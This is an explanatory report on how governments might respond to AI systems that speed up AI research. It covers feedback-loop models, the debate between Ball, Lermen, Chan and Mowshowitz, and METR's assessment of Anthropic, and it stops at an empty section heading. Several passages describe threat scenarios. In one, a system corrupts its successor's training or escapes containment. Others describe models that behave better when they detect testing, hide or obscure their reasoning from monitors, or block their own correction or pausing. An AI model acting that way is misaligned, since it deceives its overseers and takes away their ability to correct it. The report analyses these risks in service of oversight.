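# Government policy on AI systems that speed up AI research

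## How AI speeds up AI research, and why governments care

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop AI by writing code, designing and running experiments, and analysing results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report doing this. They are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier developers often use a new model for their own research before they release it.

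I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The idea remained speculative for decades. Governments now care about it because a few private companies do a modest version of this every day, using AI to help build better AI, and outsiders know mostly what those companies choose to publish.

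### From idea to training run

A frontier model begins as a set of ideas for improving on the last one, such as a better way to filter the training text. An engineer turns an idea into code and tests it on a small model, using the company's chips. Someone then analyses the result and decides whether the gain is likely to hold at full size. The successful ideas go into a training run, which sets the new model's internal parameters and can occupy a large cluster of chips for three months or more.

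AI has gone furthest in the coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change at one company: until 2023 people wrote the code themselves, then they pasted in snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that some research staff now delegate all of their coding. (The paper has 22 authors, among them Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.)

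*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises what developers publish about their own models. In experiments, the models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging. In analysis, language models now grade the output of other models on a huge scale, a job that used to need human judgement, but people still do most of the interpreting when a result is strange.

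AI's contribution to research ideas is harder to judge. In some tests, AI systems have beaten experts at predicting which research ideas will work, and one automated pipeline produced a paper that passed peer review, though at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer. Humans still choose research directions, divide chips among projects and decide whether to launch training runs, although AI supplies a growing part of what goes into those runs. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mentions a company employee who had used AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

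### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) has no settled meaning. Some use it broadly for a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. Others reserve the term for the point at which no human directs the work. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which collects sixty years of usage, includes Clark's distinction between a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its own successor autonomously, and a "prosaic" one, in which the AI companies' productivity compounds. The policy writer Dean Ball draws a similar line between weak and strong recursion. In an older and narrower sense, the term means a single AI rewriting the algorithm it is running on. Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* traces this sense to Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008.

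A company can therefore say quite truthfully that RSI has begun, and its rival can say just as truthfully that it has not.

Cunningham and his co-authors avoid the term and ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the company added no staff, chips or other outside input. Full automation does not guarantee such acceleration, because good ideas may become harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows. It is not necessary either. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) builds a model in which people always keep some share of the research tasks, but progress can still run away if that share shrinks fast enough. Full automation might therefore be the wrong signal for governments to wait for.

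### The feedback loop in one number

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI does all of its research. The company's software efficiency is the amount of research work it gets out of those chips. If efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many automated researchers.

Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains that the effort has to be cumulative because a technology depends on all the work done so far. For example, a company that doubles its workforce overnight does not immediately have technology that is twice as good.

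To double its efficiency, the company must multiply its cumulative effort by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before it. But the workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

| *r* | Work for the next doubling | Time for the next doubling | Successive doublings, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
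| 0.7 | 2.7 times as much | about 35% longer | 12, 16, 22, 29 months |
| 1.0 | 2 times as much | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12 months |
| 1.4 | 1.6 times as much | about 18% shorter | 12, 10, 8, 7 months |

In the top row, AI does all the research and its gains feed back into more research, but progress still slows, so a feedback loop does not by itself mean that progress will speed up. In the bottom row, taken literally, each doubling takes less time than the last until efficiency becomes infinite after about five and a half years. No real system can do that, and *r* must fall below 1 at some point as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how far off those limits are.

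Existing estimates of *r* are shaky. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. In two of the three, the 90% interval extends well below 1. Ho and Whitfill say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that research on the question has used flawed data and models. They measured research labour by counting authors on published papers. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from hardware, which would make the true *r* lower.

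Chan and colleagues calculate that, with *r* at about 1.4, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within roughly a year and a half of full automation. In their calculation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, compared with 82% in the table. Their doublings shorten faster because they use estimates in which doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace of discovery.

### What the model leaves out

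The most serious omission is computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's do. But those researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

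Whether this stops the loop depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this in two ways. In their baseline model, thinking and computing power were good substitutes, which would let the loop run. When they accounted for experiments having to grow along with frontier models, the two became strong complements, so more thinking would achieve little without more chips.

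The main question is whether small experiments can show what will work in a big model. Sometimes they can, and developers already extrapolate from very small models. But some of the most important advances barely show at small scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, yields large gains when computing power is plentiful but fairly small gains when it is limited.

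The simple model also assumes that AI can do every research task. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can't reach some of them. Long training runs take time no matter how many researchers are waiting, and useful training data may run short. However, the model is cautious in assuming fixed hardware, because companies keep buying chips, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out.

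Tadepalli drops the assumption of full automation and splits AI progress in two: the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and the research output it gets from each chip on those tasks. Each has its own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1 for progress to run away. His central estimates are 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, with wide margins on both, and a runaway acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. That figure leaves out the limits on computing power for experiments and training. The more useful result may be how strongly the outcome depends on the pace of efficiency progress. Progress runs away in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Better data on how quickly frontier models are becoming more efficient would therefore greatly narrow the uncertainty, and the developers are the ones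 placed to supply it.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the current loop and concluded that it is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

Their test multiplies three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. The return on research effort is about 1, since algorithms and research inputs have both been growing roughly threefold a year. The response of AI capability to better algorithms is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmark results on one scale. The third quantity is how much research effort rises when the models improve, and nobody has measured it well. It must be at least 0.15 for the product to pass 1, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than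 Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI clearly sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI speeds them up about fourfold, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points.

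The gap between 9% and 15% is less reassuring than it looks. The 9% is probably too high, because it relies on people's impressions of their own productivity and because faster staff speed up only part of a process that also depends on chips. But the 15% could be too high as well. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, and the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold for the whole development process. Using tenfold instead, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%. An average over 16 points also hides any recent rise, and the paper's authors think the newest gains in capability are worth more to research than the older ones were. "Not yet" is a fair reading of the evidence, but it may not hold for long. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a research note on the paper by two of its authors, says that an extended and rapid acceleration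 cannot be ruled out.

### Why experts read the same evidence differently

More data would help, but perhaps less than one would hope. *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report based on a July 2025 workshop, found that the AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts there kept talking past one another because they pictured the process differently. Some imagined AI taking over ever more of the work, with each gain speeding up the next. Others expected the same growing automation but thought the speedup would fade, because each improvement would take more resources than the last. A third picture drew on Amdahl's law from computer science, which says that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the pace of the whole. In a fourth, human researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so progress may be fast but people remain central to it.

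People who hold either view can explain evidence that seems to contradict it. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress took it as a sign of limited general intelligence. People who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the model to the computer and predicted that models would soon catch up. As AI takes over more research tasks, one side sees the feedback loop speeding up. The other replies that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, so fast progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. Since the workshop, AI's share of the code at Anthropic has risen above 80%, which both sides can explain without changing their views.

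Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly AI advances from engineering to experiments, then ideas, and finally research leadership. They concede that this approach has a serious weakness. The clearest warning could come last, because good data on the most advanced tasks may not appear until shortly before full automation.

### Why it concerns the public

The participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and that governments should prepare. Their main reasons for preparing, like those of Chan and colleagues, were speed, secrecy and loss of human control.

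Speed matters because protecting people often takes longer than harming them. AI might help to design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person after another. Legislatures and courts are slower still. Faster progress would also bring cures sooner, so delay can do harm too. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely, in the near term, to speed up fields such as software and mathematics, where a machine can check its own answers, than the whole economy. If the acceleration is limited to those fields, everyone else would have more time.

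Secrecy is a concern because a company could use the world's most capable AI system internally for months while the public, and perhaps the government, judges the state of AI by an older one. Companies have an ordinary reason for secrecy, since their research methods are commercially valuable, and some reason to publish selectively, since investors follow what they say. A large hidden lead would also give a company power over its competitors and possibly over the state.

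Loss of control is the most disputed of the three. If AI does more of the research, and faster, people will read less of it and understand less of what they do read. A flaw in one model could then pass unnoticed into its successor. In the worst case Chan and colleagues describe, a system with its own aims deliberately corrupts the training of the next one or escapes from the computers meant to contain it.

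Governments already have tools for industries that know more than their regulators do. American nuclear plants have resident inspectors, and national banks have federal examiners. For AI, the ordinary tools are those that bring out information or check a company's claims, without limiting how fast it may go:

- disclosure rules, including the securities laws that govern what a company must tell investors;
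- audits, in which outsiders test whether a company keeps its own safety promises;
- incident reporting, with protection for employees who come forward;
- technical agencies that can test models themselves, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

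## The argument for a measured response, and the argument against it

All of these tools leave the company to decide what to build and how quickly. Dean Ball has made a careful case for governments going little further than that. Some of his critics want governments to have limits ready before they need them, and others want the companies to stop.

### Ball's case for restraint

Ball published his argument in two parts on 5 and 12 February 2026. He begins *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* by claiming that the automation of AI research is already under way and that nearly all of it will happen out of public view. He expects each frontier developer's effective workforce to grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with AI agents making up most of it. He asks the reader to grant four things: that AI research consists largely of tasks like optimising software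 and testing experiments, that much of this work is software engineering, that models are getting good at it, and that the companies are telling the truth about their plans and progress.

The effects of the automation are much less clear. Ball imagines a bystander who may not notice the enormous difference between a sports car passing at 200 miles an hour and another at 300, but would notice if the second car took off and flew. Automated research could likewise speed up familiar progress, or it could change what AI is. People who expect the milder outcome point to diminishing returns. Those who expect a larger change reply that each year human researchers already find ways to get about four times as much out of the same computing power, and that plenty of easy improvements remain.

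In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball gives a range for how much automated research could speed up AI progress. New models used to come out every six to nine months, but the gap fell to three or four months after developers learned to train models that reason at length before answering. At the low end, automated research would bring noticeably better models every month or two. At the high end, it would lead to superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years. He thinks something in between is most likely. But even the low end would matter for national security and the economy, and he considers the width of the range itself a reason to act.

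According to Ball, in February there were no security standards for frontier models, no requirement to test AI systems engineered by other AI systems, and no specific legal limit on what a company could do with the results. But he opposes adding such standards yet. He doubts that officials could design any of them well, and thinks trying would probably make safety practices worse. He also argues that advanced AI will change what standards can achieve and what people want from them. For these reasons, he says the job calls for the "comparatively dull idioms of technocratic policymaking," and he prefers to keep trusting the companies, with private auditors checking whether they keep their own safety promises.

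His doubt about officials is reasonable, given how quickly the technology changes. The argument for waiting until officials understand AI better is weaker, because they will understand it better every year, so the same argument would always justify waiting longer.

### Weak and strong recursion

Ball had joined OpenAI by November 2026. He returned to the subject in his own name and says his views are not the company's, but OpenAI would lose a great deal from a ban on automated AI research, which he was arguing against. He was responding to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Some people in AI safety said the finding made them feel physically ill.

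Ball thinks they were confusing two processes, weak and strong recursion. Recursion is weak when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers use software to write software. This is the normal pattern in the history of technology, and Ball stresses that it is powerful. Strong recursion requires a technology that can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. As far as he knows, that has never happened. Even people don't do this, since parents pass on knowledge but do not design better brains for their children.

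Ball reads the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI as showing a large and growing amount of weak recursion and almost no strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that human researchers did much of the specifying, in pursuit of goals their managers had set. He also notes that companies have vastly increased the computing power they use to run models for research. If that increase drives the acceleration, the money available will limit it.

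Ball bases his policy on this distinction. He thinks companies should never hand control of AI development to AI, even if that would speed it up, and he wants laws that keep people in control in practice as well as on paper. For weak recursion, he would require the largest developers to give outside evaluators access, disclose worrying incidents, maintain strong cybersecurity and submit to audits. He would not ban it, because the same skill in chemistry or biology that could help an attacker could also produce new materials and medicines. A ban would also hurt safety work, because developers use AI to monitor other AI agents, defend their networks and study how models work. Ball thinks safety research might be impossible without AI.

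The distinction between weak and strong recursion is useful, but weak recursion can be dangerous too. Ball himself says that within a year or so it could bring faster progress than any yet seen, and with it more dangerous models. A system that can help design a pathogen is no safer because people directed its development. Strong recursion adds the loss of human control, and here his proposal runs into the problem he raised in February. Officials who cannot write a good test for an AI-built model may find "practical control" just as hard to define.

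### Lermen's three risks

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) gives three reasons to doubt that people could stay in control even if a law required it.

The most concrete problem is the amount of material. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ten thousand AI agents, each producing about a thousand tokens a second, would generate roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, averaged over the week, or about one ten-thousandth of that output. If the number of agents grows in line with the world's AI computing capacity, the share those thousand people could read falls to about one millionth by 2030.

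People can oversee work without reading all of it. The head of a large company reads a tiny fraction of what the staff write and relies on other people to summarise it. But AI would have to write these summaries, and the readers would need to know that it was doing so honestly. Some developers hope to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but models don't always write down the reasoning they actually use. Some researchers are also training models to reason in a form that people cannot read, and an automated researcher looking for efficiency might adopt such a method itself. Studies of older kinds of automation have also found that people stop checking a machine when it has been right for a while.

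Lermen's second risk is that the process amplifies itself. He supposes that an AI researcher's capability *C* improves at a rate proportional to its current level:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, which gives *C*(*t*) = *C*₀e^(*kt*)

This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. It matches the row for *r* = 1 in the earlier table, so the equation alone does not produce an explosion. It is alarming because the doublings might be short. Computing capacity has been doubling every 7 months, and better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every 8 months. The rates add, so the combined doubling time *τ* satisfies 1/*τ* = 1/7 + 1/8, which gives about 3.7 months. However, those trends come mostly from years when people did the research, so they don't measure what automation adds. Lermen also accepts that his model leaves out the bottlenecks described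 in the previous section. This part of the argument adds little to the more detailed models of the feedback loop.

His third and more original risk is that automation may speed up capability research much more than alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend and checking that they do). A program either passes its tests or fails them, so an automated researcher has a score to improve. Honesty is much harder to score, partly because a model may notice that it is being tested. Lermen cites an Anthropic evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in which tools for reading the model's internal activity found signs of such awareness in 29% of transcripts, while the model mentioned it in about 1%. When the evaluators suppressed the internal signal, bad behaviour rose modestly, which suggests that the ordinary test had made the model look slightly better behaved than it was.

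On the other side, Chan and colleagues cite AI agents that worked on a safety research problem by themselves and found better solutions than human experts had. But comparing solutions requires a way to rank them, and many safety questions have none, including how a system should behave when the people it answers to give it conflicting instructions.

Lermen and Ball disagree most directly about how AI will affect safety research. Ball fears that this research would suffer without AI's help, while Lermen fears that it will fall behind as AI takes on more of the work. Both could be right, so a regulator would want to know how much of a developer's automated research goes into safety and whether the results are reliable. Lermen thinks that, at worst, safety could fall so far behind that nobody can correct the mistake. Today a company that finds a flaw can return to an older model, retrain the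 new one or pause, but a sufficiently capable system might prevent it from doing any of these.

### Preparing limits, or stopping

Lermen does not propose a policy to match, but Chan and colleagues do. Like Ball, they want to know much more about what goes on inside the companies, but they also ask governments to prepare limits. They suggest that governments consider letting development continue only if a company has adequate safety measures, or capping how far capabilities may rise within a given period. They also want governments to consider options to pause particular research jobs in data centres, and requirements to run some automated research systems on isolated networks.

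The argument for preparing now is that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have to design their responses beforehand and activate them as the evidence came in. Another concern is war. A country with a modest military lead might use an intelligence explosion to make it decisive, and a rival that expected this might strike first. Proposed measures include war games, shared incident reports and research on how countries could verify an agreement. Governments could address the imbalance that worries Lermen by supporting safety research with prizes, tax incentives or computing power.

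OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, is one of the authors. He and Ball, who also works there, have therefore publicly reached different conclusions, though neither speaks for the company. Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

Chan and colleagues offer these limits as options, and they give a reason for caution that Ball could also have given, which is that a badly designed power might let a government slow every company except the one it favours. The plan's bigger weakness is that its trigger is undefined. Governments are meant to act when evidence of an intelligence explosion arrives, but Chan and colleagues say in a note that the term still needs a precise definition.

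Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wants to go further. In his response to METR's assessment, he reasons that the pace of progress has already roughly doubled, that there is no clear bottleneck, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He expects that this would probably kill everyone. If so, he argues, governments should not let anyone pursue it, and the companies should not wait for governments to stop them. He allows that the estimates may be wrong, bottlenecks may appear, or the effects may be smaller than he expects. He also wants Congress to obtain the full METR report, which Anthropic heavily redacted before publication.

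If Mowshowitz is right about the danger, the lost benefits Ball lists don't justify the risk, because survival is worth waiting a few more years for medicines. If the danger is remote, many people would die during the same delay for little gain in safety. Measurements of research speed can show how soon the question will matter, but they can't settle how likely a disaster is. Both men accept that AI is speeding up AI research, and they would probably still disagree about a ban even with perfect measurements.

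### Whether an outsider could see the change

Ball's policy requires someone to tell weak recursion from strong. Two companies could both have AI write all their code and run all their experiments. In one, senior researchers choose the research directions and understand the results. In the other, AI agents also choose the directions, and a busy manager approves nearly everything they recommend. By Ball's standard, people are in control only at the first company, but both can truthfully report that AI writes 100% of the code and that a person signs off on every training run.

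The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor guide. A better one is the share of research that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which Chan and colleagues report rose at Anthropic from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But that figure doesn't show whether the supervisors could have caught a serious mistake. Chan and colleagues want companies to report more, including where they use AI in high-stakes research decisions, how people oversee it, and how the company decides to give it a larger role. Those details are much closer to the distinction Ball wants to make. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting laws either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what to measure, and that the companies' voluntary figures are patchy.

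Only the companies have most of this information, and they have reasons to keep it private. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical of the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he too points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at the time. Without this information, sceptics and worried officials cannot check whether the claimed speedup is real or whether the situation is worse than reported.

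Released models alone are not enough evidence either. Someone who looked only at those could take Anthropic's recent progress for a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of improvement. The unreleased models made this hard to believe. Ball had predicted something similar in February, writing that most of the public and most policymakers might not notice even a dramatic acceleration at first.

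So an outsider with only published information probably could not see the change. An evaluator inside the company, who could read the records of important decisions and question the people who made them, would have a much better chance. Ball supports putting evaluators there, but they matter more to his argument than he acknowledges. Without that access, enforcing a law that allows weak recursion and forbids strong recursion would depend on the companies' own descriptions of themselves.

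### Whether there would be time to act

The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate gives some idea of how much warning a government might get. They assume that software quality first doubles 4.5 months after full automation, and working through the later, shorter doublings gives this timetable:

| Months after full automation | Pace of progress compared with the start |
|---|---|
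| 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 8 | 1.7 times |
| 12.5 | 3 times |
| 15 | 5 times |
| 17 | 11 times |

The pace takes about a year to triple, then nearly quadruples in less than five more months. For the first few months, the acceleration is small enough that analysts could disagree about whether it is real, and by the time they agreed, little time would be left to pass a law.

The timetable depends on the uncertain value of *r* and leaves out the bottlenecks already described. It also starts at full automation. Research may speed up well before that, which would give governments an earlier warning if they had the data to notice the speedup.

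There are good reasons to expect longer. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The previous section's figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a much smaller gap, about 1.7 times (15% divided by 9%). The methods differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but both imply that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Naam still expects AI to progress extremely fast, and he warns that forecasters have often underestimated it.

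A shortage of data could also slow AI progress. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can make its own training material in mathematics by generating problems and keeping the ones whose answers check out. This is harder in fields without a quick check, and models still learn much less from each example than people do. Chan and colleagues say that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. But AI research does have quick checks, because an agent can change some code and see whether the model improves. A data shortage might therefore hold back AI's progress in biology for years before it held back AI research.

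Governments cannot be sure they will have enough time to prepare. If Naam is right, preparing early will have taken some money and effort, but if the timetable above is roughly right, preparing late will be nearly worthless. Ball's objection still applies to badly drafted limits, which can do harm from the day they take effect. It applies much less to powers to collect information, since an official can ask how a company makes its decisions without knowing the right safety standard. Emergency limits fall somewhere in between, because lawmakers can write and debate them now without bringing them into force but still have to decide what would trigger them.

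### What 25 researchers expected

AI researchers disagree about more than timelines. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier developers, nine were academics, and the other five came from other companies and nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 put automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because they thought it would make every other risk arrive faster, and 17 worried that institutions would not keep up. Seventeen described much the same path, with AI going from coding assistant to collaborator to a system that completes whole research projects. They disagreed about how clear that path is. Field's later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), reports that 12 of the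 21 who clearly addressed the question expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Sixteen of the 25 expressed doubt at some point that the improvements would compound, but only two clearly dismissed the possibility.

Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path, while academics were more likely to see serious obstacles. Interviewees suggested that believers go to work at the companies, that researchers there watch each model beat expectations, and that the companies have investors to impress. One academic said that raising the subject at a university could get you taken for a crackpot. Both groups therefore have reasons to be biased, in opposite directions, and it would be a mistake to assume that the company researchers are more confident simply because they are better informed.

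The researchers' expectations about secrecy support the worry about what outsiders can see. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten thought companies would reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, four expected a full public release, and six expected something more complicated, such as the sale of a weaker version. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected companies or governments to keep such models increasingly to themselves. The usual reasons for expecting internal use were that a release would help competitors and that a company might earn more by using its limited chips for its own research. Those who expected a public release thought companies would need the revenue too badly to hold their models back.

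Field and colleagues asked about "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments. Opinion was split. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even supporters saw problems. A precise threshold is easier to enforce but fits the actual danger less well. Compliance would be hard to verify. A red line could also block useful work if drawn too early, and would be useless if drawn too late.

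Many of the doubters preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on the automation of research and more information about internal use, though how many is less clear. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured such measures, but in the body of the paper, only five clearly preferred them to rigid thresholds, often without being asked directly. Both can be true, since someone can want more transparency and red lines too. The interviews suggest a broad wish for information but show no agreement on limits.

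The interviews warrant some caution. The interviewers invited 182 people, many of whom they found through personal contacts or papers on the subject, so the 25 who took part are not a cross-section of the field. The interviews also took place before the events of 2026.

Field's own recommendations go beyond transparency. He wants Congress to question company leaders and senior researchers under oath, and CAISI to publish regular forecasts and hold anonymous interviews with company staff. He also wants the government to pay for research on verifying international agreements, because a limit nobody can verify is hard to enforce. If progress slows on its own, he argues, the government will have lost very little by preparing.

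### Four questions for any tool

People who disagree about how far governments should go can still judge a particular tool by the same questions:

1. Does it reveal what matters? The share of code that AI writes is easy to publish, but an official needs to know who chooses the experiments and whether anyone understands the results.
2. Can anyone check the information? The companies hold most of the evidence and have money at stake in how it looks.
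3. Does it arrive in time? On the timetable above, a company could truthfully report a pace 30% above normal one year and nearly eight times normal the next.
4. Can it change what a company does? A regulator may learn of a danger and have no power to act on it, while investors or customers might be able to put pressure on the company without any new law.

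## Measuring the speed-up: METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until November 2026, nearly everything the public knew about the speed of automated AI research came from the companies doing it. Their figures give some information about how the companies work, but none measures how fast AI is progressing.

### What the companies count

The best-known figure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its working software in May 2026. It also said each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2021–2024. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

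Once AI writes all of the company's code, the share of code written by AI stays at 100% whether the company's progress then doubles or stalls. The number of lines can keep rising, but more code isn't necessarily better code, and Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In a July note, Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies about research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output. He offers this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. Claude checked his mathematics, but no human other than Kwa did.

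Anthropic also made its own estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August, meaning that Claude completed the work with only high-level supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, as it acknowledged in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. A rising share shows that staff are delegating more, but not how quickly the work gets done or how much it improves the next model. For example, Claude might lead a hundred minor experiments while one human idea accounts for most of the improvement.

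OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". Its post *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This milestone does not measure how much the system speeds up research. OpenAI also wrote the definition and judged that it had met it.

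The acceleration factor is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. If the factor is 2, a company now makes as much progress in six months as it made in a year during the reference period. Calculating the factor requires a measure of capability that is consistent over several years and covers models the company has not released.

### A wider set of measurements

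A government would want to know more than the pace of progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how much of the research AI does, how fast AI progresses as a result, and whether people can still oversee the work. The paper focuses particularly on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

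Automation could widen or narrow that gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend the time checking results. But they could also spend it on more capability research, and without hands-on work they may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

The proposals differ in who would collect each metric and who would see it:

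| Who | What they would do | Metrics to start with |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Compare how far AI speeds up safety research and capability research | Tests on research tasks, staff surveys and, with more effort, randomised trials comparing people with AI |
| Companies | Track how automation affects oversight | AI's use in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do |
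| Companies | Track how much research AI does | Number of researchers, how the company divides its computing power, the share of research spending that goes on capital |
| Governments | Set up confidential reporting, perhaps as totals for the whole industry | AI's use in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts the research, division of computing power, capital share |
| Outside researchers | Make estimates from public sources and build survey and time-tracking tools | Division of computing power, number of researchers |

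No single metric is reliable, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues want people to read the metrics together. For example, handing more high-stakes decisions to AI could be harmless if the AI decides well, but it would be much more worrying if reviewers were also finding more defects in the AI's work.

Confidential reporting would let a company disclose commercially sensitive figures without showing them to its competitors. Industry-wide totals would protect those figures better, but they could hide a surge at a single company, which a government would want to notice. A government that receives only totals would therefore need a way to request individual companies' figures.

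### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR in at a time when nobody had compelled a company to hand over this kind of data. A small METR team worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

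The team set out to learn whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether some bottleneck was likely to stop it. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it saw, which included:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts that AI agents spent on them;
- past gains in the efficiency of algorithms, data and computing power;
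- training compute (the computing power used to train models) in many areas of research, and spending over time on running AI agents;
- staff numbers, and which people Anthropic credited with which advances;
- internal surveys, counts of code, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously.

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Chan, Padarath and colleagues had proposed several of these items, including staff numbers, surveys and computing power. An evaluator with enough access can evidently collect them, which answers one practical doubt about the proposal.

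*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. The interviews excluded some sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who spent much time collecting data, analysing it and commenting on METR's work. This was a sensible way to use 11 weeks, because the two probably knew more about the subject than anyone else at the company, but it meant that METR was checking Anthropic's figures partly with Anthropic's help.

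### From benchmark scores to "twice as fast"

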